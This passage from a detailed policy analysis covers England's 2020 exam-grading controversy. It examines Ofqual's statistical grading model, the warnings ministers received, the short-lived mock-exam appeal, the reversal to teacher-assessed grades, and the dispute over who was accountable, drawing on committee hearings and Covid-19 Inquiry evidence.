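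Some GCSE subjects have two tiers of exam, and students entered for the easier foundation tier cannot normally get more than a grade 5. Kim Johnson, a Labour member, pointed out that the model had given some of them higher grades. Meadows said this was deliberate and affected fewer than 1% of foundation-tier students. Each centre had ranked both tiers in a single list, so capping foundation-tier grades at 5 would have meant either overriding the teachers' order or limiting the grades of higher-tier students ranked just below a capped student.

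Members also doubted that enough independent experts had examined the model. Halfon said that Ofqual's conditions had kept the Royal Statistical Society from helping. Meadows did not address this point, but replied that one member of Ofqual's external advisory group also sat on the society's education policy group. Others came from bodies such as Ofsted, UCAS and the University of Oxford, and only one worked for an organisation linked to an exam board. The group had relevant expertise, but including one of the society's members was not the same as having the society review the model.

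Mearns wanted Ofqual to give every school's submissions to a trusted third party, such as the society, for a "deep forensic analysis". Taylor said the data were too confidential to publish, but he agreed that independent researchers must have secure access to them.

### Would a better algorithm have helped?

Taylor rejected the idea that a better algorithm would have made the grades fair. His main evidence was Scotland, which he said had done more to combine teachers' grades with statistical predictions. Scottish students received their results on 4 August, with about three-quarters of teachers' grades unchanged, compared with 58.7% at A-level in England. But the Scottish Government apologised on 10 August and withdrew all the lowered grades the next day.

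This is reasonable evidence that giving teachers' grades more weight would not have saved the English results, but weaker evidence that the choice of model did not matter. Taylor said the initial objection in Scotland was that the results had penalised disadvantaged communities, which he believed the English model had not done. A different model might also have given fewer students the wrong grade, even if the public had still rejected it.

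Ofqual had looked at ways of blending the two sources. Meadows said it had tried using the shape of a centre's CAGs, such as a cluster of students at A and another at D, to guide the calculated grades. It found that differences in teachers' optimism made this less accurate. The interim report also sets out a formula that would have given CAGs some weight in classes of every size:

blended share = (H × model's share + 6 × CAG share) ÷ (H + 6)

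Here H is the same harmonic mean that Ofqual used to define small classes. If the invented centre from the worked example, with 50 entrants, had 150 over the previous three years, H would be 75. The model predicted 14% at A or above and the teachers 24%, so the blend would give 14.7%, which is still seven students. For a class with an H of 20, the CAGs would have had a weight of 23%. This formula would have helped some medium-sized classes but done almost nothing for the large colleges that MPs were most worried about.

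### Private candidates

Home-educated students and adult learners often had no teacher who could supply a CAG. Swan said the exam boards had found a couple of extra centres with experience of such students and had extended the deadline so that these centres could set and judge their work. About 3,300 private candidates received an A-level grade, fewer than in a normal year. Swan thought the students who missed out most were probably those hoping to take an A-level in a language they spoke at home but did not study at school. Anyone without a grade had to wait for the autumn exams. Taylor agreed that private candidates were among those who had lost most from the cancellation.

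### The grades that replaced the calculated ones

In November 2020 Ofqual compared the CAGs, calculated grades and final grades with the results of 2018 and 2019. Roberts and Danechi quote its finding that the calculated grades would have followed the established relationships between students' characteristics and their results more closely than the final grades did. But the differences were small, and Ofqual found no sign that the final grades had systematically disadvantaged any group.

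Ofqual's researchers returned to the teachers' judgements in 2021 in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. They found that the CAGs were on average about half a grade higher than earlier years' results, at both GCSE and A-level. Once they allowed for normal variation between years, most of the relationships between grades and the other features they studied had not changed substantially. Prior attainment was by far the strongest predictor of a student's grade, slightly more so than in earlier years. They concluded that teachers' grades had been more generous than exam grades, but that teachers had not introduced substantial bias.

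That is reassuring about the broad groups the committee had worried about in July. It does not rule out unfair treatment of individual students, or bias in the exam results used for comparison. The average rise of half a grade was also not spread evenly. In Ofqual's earlier figures, CAGs narrowed the gap between the best-off and poorest thirds at C or above, but widened it at A* from 3 points in 2019 to 4.4.

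## Who decided, who was warned and who answered for it

Halfon opened the 2 September hearing by summing up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor replied that Ofqual accepted its share of responsibility. Halfon asked him which body had authority over which decisions, to establish how large that share was.

Taylor told the Education Committee that the Secretary of State decides policy and Ofqual implements it within the limits of its statutory duties. Ofqual can refuse a direction that would directly contradict those duties, but must otherwise carry it out. By this account, Williamson decided to cancel exams and use calculated grades, and Ofqual designed the algorithm. Taylor agreed when Halfon suggested that Ofqual had made all the decisions on the algorithm.

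Taylor also called the design "a process of continuous collaboration", overseen by a programme board that included the DfE and the exam boards. The schools minister, Nick Gibb, said in the 9 September debate published as the House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) that he had met senior Ofqual staff every week while they developed the model and had raised problems with them, but that the decisions were Ofqual's.

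Ofqual had more legal room to refuse ministerial directions than it used. It told the Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that it had to act compatibly with its objectives "so far as reasonably practicable". It had to consider a direction but did not have to obey it. Williamson told the Education Committee on 16 September 2020 that Ofqual did not have to follow his directions and was technically more answerable to the committee than to him.

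By Taylor's own test, Ofqual might have had grounds to refuse the direction, because Collier had pointed out beforehand that it would conflict with Ofqual's objectives. Taylor thought it would have been unreasonable for a regulator to ignore the Secretary of State merely because it doubted that the public would trust the grades. His view had some merit, since ministers had already cancelled the exams and students needed something in their place. But the doubt was a substantive concern, because public confidence was one of Ofqual's statutory objectives.

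Taylor and the DfE disagreed about how ministers reached the original decision. Taylor said Williamson cancelled exams and chose calculated grades "without further consultation with Ofqual" after receiving its advice of 16 March. Michelle Dyson, the DfE's director for qualifications, told the committee that Collier and Meadows attended a "critical meeting" on 17 March, and that Williamson phoned Collier the next afternoon before his announcement. Williamson said that by 18 March Collier no longer thought summer exams were viable. Taylor may have meant that nobody asked Ofqual to approve the final choice, but his claim as worded is hard to reconcile with the meeting and phone call Dyson described.

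### The warnings before results day

In its paper of 16 March, Ofqual set out 11 options but considered only three viable. It ranked calculated grades last, behind socially distanced exams and delayed ones, and Taylor called them the "worst-case scenario". He said Ofqual had also raised the possibility of a teacher certificate, which would not have been presented as an exam grade. According to Swan, Ofqual warned in the paper that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to moderate teachers' estimates in a way that was fair to every student.

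On 1 May a paper to a group of ministers warned of widespread dissatisfaction among students, schools and colleges, and of a risk to public confidence.

Sir Jon Coles, a former director general at the DfE, told Ofqual in meetings in May, June and July that it could not produce a workable model in the time available. In July he also wrote and spoke to ministers, warning that the approach risked getting hundreds of thousands of results wrong. Williamson said that he and Gibb had each met Coles, and that an emergency meeting with Ofqual had followed. When Halfon asked whether he had then told Ofqual to make changes, Williamson replied that Coles's concerns and the committee's July report had led to the changes to appeals on 6 August.

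Those changes did not alter the model. Gibb told MPs that the DfE had passed Coles's concerns to Ofqual and received assurances. Taylor said Ofqual had talked to Coles several times and taken his comments seriously while testing ways to use the CAGs. Ministers and Ofqual therefore did respond to Coles's warning that the method would fail, but both went ahead with it.

About two weeks before results day, Cambridge Assessment, the organisation behind the exam board OCR, raised the problem of outliers, students whose calculated grades looked wrong. It had found them using some of Ofqual's techniques and some of its own. Meadows said Ofqual was already discussing such students with ministers. Kim Johnson told her that Cambridge Assessment had written to the committee the night before the hearing, saying it had offered help but nobody had asked it to review the final model. Meadows answered that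 Cambridge Assessment's technical staff had commented on the model throughout, and that the exam boards had raised no concerns when they signed off the final requirements.

The last warning came in a briefing for No 10 on 7 August. Swan said it covered the risk to outliers and to centres expecting better results, and the effect on small entries, including those at independent schools. Students and MPs complained about the same issues a week later.

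Ministers therefore knew what kinds of unfairness to expect, but it is less clear that they knew the scale. Taylor said Ofqual had raised the model's limited accuracy with them from its first paper onwards. But Halfon, writing to Williamson on the committee's behalf in November (*Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, 2020), could not establish whether Ofqual had told ministers to expect accuracy of only about 60%.

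In the Commons, the Conservative MP John Redwood asked Williamson whether Ofqual had also assured him, until the policy had to change, that the system would work. Williamson said it had. This is compatible with Swan's list of warnings, because Ofqual had warned that individual students would get the wrong grades but had assured ministers that the model was fair to disadvantaged and ethnic-minority students as groups. Williamson's questions after the Scottish results were mainly about groups.

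One of the original safeguards had also disappeared by then. Taylor said that in March there had been "a strong belief" that the autumn exams would compensate students who received a wrong grade, and that universities could hold places open until January. Schools then stayed closed for longer than expected, and nobody arranged late entry to university. By July, he said, the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative. With a month to go, that was a good moment to reconsider the whole policy, but ministers and Ofqual changed only the appeals.

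Williamson and Gibb stressed that they had not seen results for individual schools or students until 13 August, which Dyson confirmed was normal. Before results week the DfE had received figures on grade inflation in certain subjects and on how often the model lowered grades in different socioeconomic groups, but little else. Without school-level data, ministers could not have named the colleges that would suffer, but this does not explain why the complaints surprised them, since the briefing of 7 August had described the types of centre and student at risk.

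### From the mock appeal to the reversal

According to Taylor, Williamson decided on 11 August, the day of the Scottish reversal, to let students in England appeal on the basis of a mock exam. He announced this on 12 August, the eve of A-level results. Under what he called a "triple lock", students could accept the calculated grade, appeal using a valid mock result, or sit an exam in the autumn. Ofqual had advised that it could not be confident of delivering this within its legal duties. Its board had no chance to consider the change before the announcement, according to minutes that Halfon cites.

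Ofqual then had to define a valid mock. Taylor said few students had sat every paper under exam conditions and had them marked to the exam standard. Heads had also taken mocks into account when they signed off the CAGs. If a school then submitted a mock as proof that a student would have done better, its head would be signing two contradictory statements.

Ofqual's solution was to cap the grade a student could get from a mock appeal at the CAG. A student with a calculated grade of C, a CAG of B and an A in the mock would get a B under Ofqual's approach, while Williamson wanted the A to stand.

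Ofqual published its criteria at about 3pm on Saturday 15 August, after clearing them with the DfE and, Taylor said, with Williamson's office. Gibb wrote to heads to explain the new appeal. In the passage Halfon quotes, Gibb said it was open to students who wanted a higher mock result to "stand instead" of their grade, and did not mention the centre assessment grade (CAG) as a limit.

Williamson phoned Collier at about 7 or 8pm, by Taylor's account. She told him that the board had made the decision and that she could not take the statement down or reverse the policy. He then phoned Taylor and asked that the board reconsider. It met at around 10pm, and Ofqual removed the criteria from its website at around 11pm.

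On 2 September, Taylor agreed when Halfon said that Ofqual took the statement down because Williamson asked it to. Williamson gave a different account on 16 September. When Halfon asked whether he had told Ofqual to remove the statement, Williamson answered, "No." He said he had approved it and was "perfectly happy" with it, but had phoned to see whether Ofqual could widen it so that a mock result could count even when it was higher than the centre assessment grade.

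The two men agreed that Williamson's office had cleared the criteria and that he phoned within hours to get them changed. Whether he explicitly asked for their removal matters more for judging his candour than for explaining what happened, because Ofqual could hardly leave the criteria online for schools to use while its board was reconsidering them. Williamson estimated that only an "exceptionally small number" of students had a mock result above their CAG.

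The board found a larger problem with the mock appeal that night. Taylor said it looked likely to in effect give 85% to 90% of candidates their CAG. The rest would miss out because they had no suitable mock, and everyone would have to wait for the appeals while university places filled up. Swan was particularly worried about private candidates, who might not have had a mock. Simply awarding the CAGs was better than restoring most of them slowly and unevenly through appeals.

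Talks continued through Sunday. Taylor said that Ofqual decided that evening to move to centre assessment grades, and that Williamson had by then accepted that any other policy was indefensible. Williamson told the House of Commons that Collier and Taylor had advised him the board was "minded" to make the change, and that he had accepted their view. By both accounts, the reversal was Ofqual's decision. Ofqual and Williamson announced the change on Monday 17 August, days after Williamson had said publicly that there would be "no U-turn, no change".

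### Was Ofqual independent?

Taylor insisted that Ofqual had acted "with full independence" over that weekend. Halfon objected that an independent regulator could have refused to take its statement down.

There is evidence for Taylor's claim. Collier refused Williamson's request on the phone, and the board never adopted his version of the mock appeal. The next day the board chose a policy that Williamson had publicly ruled out. Taylor had also told Williamson that he would have to consider resigning if the minister had no confidence in the regulator.

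But Ofqual had also agreed to implement a form of appeal it had advised against, and then withdrawn criteria it still thought sound. Taylor's reason was that the Secretary of State and Ofqual should not state different policies in public. Avoiding further confusion for students was a sensible aim, but it meant that Williamson could get a published decision suspended by disagreeing with it. Ofqual was independent enough to reject a policy it thought incompatible with its duties, but not to say so openly, which falls short of "full independence".

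Halfon said education journalists could not get answers from Ofqual, which had 11 communications staff but referred everything to the DfE. Taylor said Ofqual and the DfE were "at variance" over the mock appeal, and that speaking before they had settled it would have added to the confusion. Ofqual's silence meant that the public heard about the policy only from the DfE, whose plan Ofqual thought unworkable.

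Students taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications, suffered from the same haste. Halfon said the announcement of 17 August mentioned them in a single line. Pearson, which awards BTECs, at first thought it could leave its results unchanged, then decided that the public would not trust its calculated grades either. At about 5pm on 19 August, the evening before GCSE results day, it told schools that the BTEC results would be late. About 450,000 students were potentially affected, and some were still waiting after 28 August. Taylor apologised but said that Ofqual had no authority over Pearson's decision. That may be right, but somebody should have asked Pearson before the announcement what the switch to CAGs would mean for BTECs.

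At the end of the hearing Halfon asked whether Ofqual was fit for purpose or should return to the DfE. Taylor conceded that the summer had been "a major blow to confidence", but pointed to a decade of successful work on new GCSEs and vocational qualifications. Dame Glenys Stacey, who had just replaced Collier as acting chief regulator, said the crisis had shown why an independent regulator mattered. She promised to review Ofqual's communications and to consult more widely on the 2021 exams.

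### Who answered for it

By then Collier had resigned, as had Jonathan Slater, the DfE's permanent secretary and most senior official. Williamson stayed in office until September 2021. Kate Green, Labour's shadow education secretary, told the Commons on 9 September that "it is Ministers, not officials, who are accountable".

Her motion would have required ministers to give the committee all their correspondence on the 2020 and 2021 grades. Williamson opposed it, arguing that officials must be able to advise ministers in confidence, but he promised to provide the information the committee requested "wherever it is possible". Halfon thanked him for agreeing to send "all relevant documents", though Williamson had not promised that much. MPs rejected the motion by 327 votes to 237, according to the House of Commons' *Votes and Proceedings* (2020).

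A week later Halfon repeatedly asked Williamson whether Ofqual or his own officials had got it wrong. Williamson said everyone had been trying to achieve fairness. He defended calculated grades as the right policy in principle, saying that all four UK nations had adopted something similar and that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation had supported it. But the respondents had backed the principle of statistical standardisation, and had done so before Ofqual finished the model. Williamson admitted that he and Ofqual had kept to working arrangements designed for normal times.

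In its letter of 10 November, the committee blamed both bodies, but Ofqual more. It said the process "was mismanaged" and that Ofqual had "simply followed the ministerial direction and hoped for the best". It particularly regretted that Collier had not raised concerns when she gave evidence in June, although Ofqual's board minutes showed serious doubts about fairness to individuals. It also criticised Ofqual for not publishing the model early, but acknowledged that the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, had supported that decision. It said ministers should have sought assurances about how Ofqual was testing the model.

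The letter said there were arguments both for keeping Ofqual independent and for moving its duties into the DfE. It objected to a "half-way house" in which nobody could tell who was accountable for standards, and asked for the DfE's legal advice on what having "regard to" a direction meant. This was the right question, because Taylor had used the phrase to say that Ofqual was implementing government policy, while Williamson had used it to say that the decisions were Ofqual's.

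Halfon went further in an Education Committee (2020) press release, saying Ofqual had "buried its head in the sand" and ignored repeated warnings. That is unfair to Ofqual, which had written several of the warnings itself. The letter's complaint that Ofqual kept its doubts from Parliament is much stronger. If Collier had told MPs in June what Ofqual had told ministers in March, MPs could have questioned the policy while there was still time to change it.

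The committee never got a clear view of the ministers' side in 2020. It asked for the papers in September. On 13 November Williamson refused and offered a summary instead. Halfon replied a week later that members had unanimously decided they needed full access to the record of discussions between the DfE and Ofqual. He accepted that disclosure might make officials less frank, but thought the collapse of public confidence justified an exception. Dickens reported in *Broken promises* that the DfE also missed the committee's deadline of 23 November.

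More of the record became public in October 2025, when the Covid-19 Inquiry took evidence on children and young people. The Inquiry published the Cabinet Office's *Exam results 2020* (2020), an internal account dated a week after the reversal, and a witness statement by Collier.

Williamson gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) on 14 October. Counsel told him that Coles had called the DfE's failure to plan for school closures by mid-March 2020 "an extraordinary dereliction of duty". Williamson rejected the description but accepted that "many mistakes" had been made, and said there should have been a plan before 2020 covering a range of scenarios. He said No 10 and the Cabinet Office were taking the key decisions, and that his department received a steer to keep schools open.

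This exchange was about school closures, which were linked to the grades because ministers cancelled the exams when they closed the schools. On 4 February, almost six weeks before Ofqual sent its options paper, the government's scientific advisers had asked for work on the effects of closing schools. Williamson had told the committee in 2020 that the DfE asked Ofqual for options some weeks before 16 March. Even so, ministers had only two days between receiving the paper and cancelling the exams.
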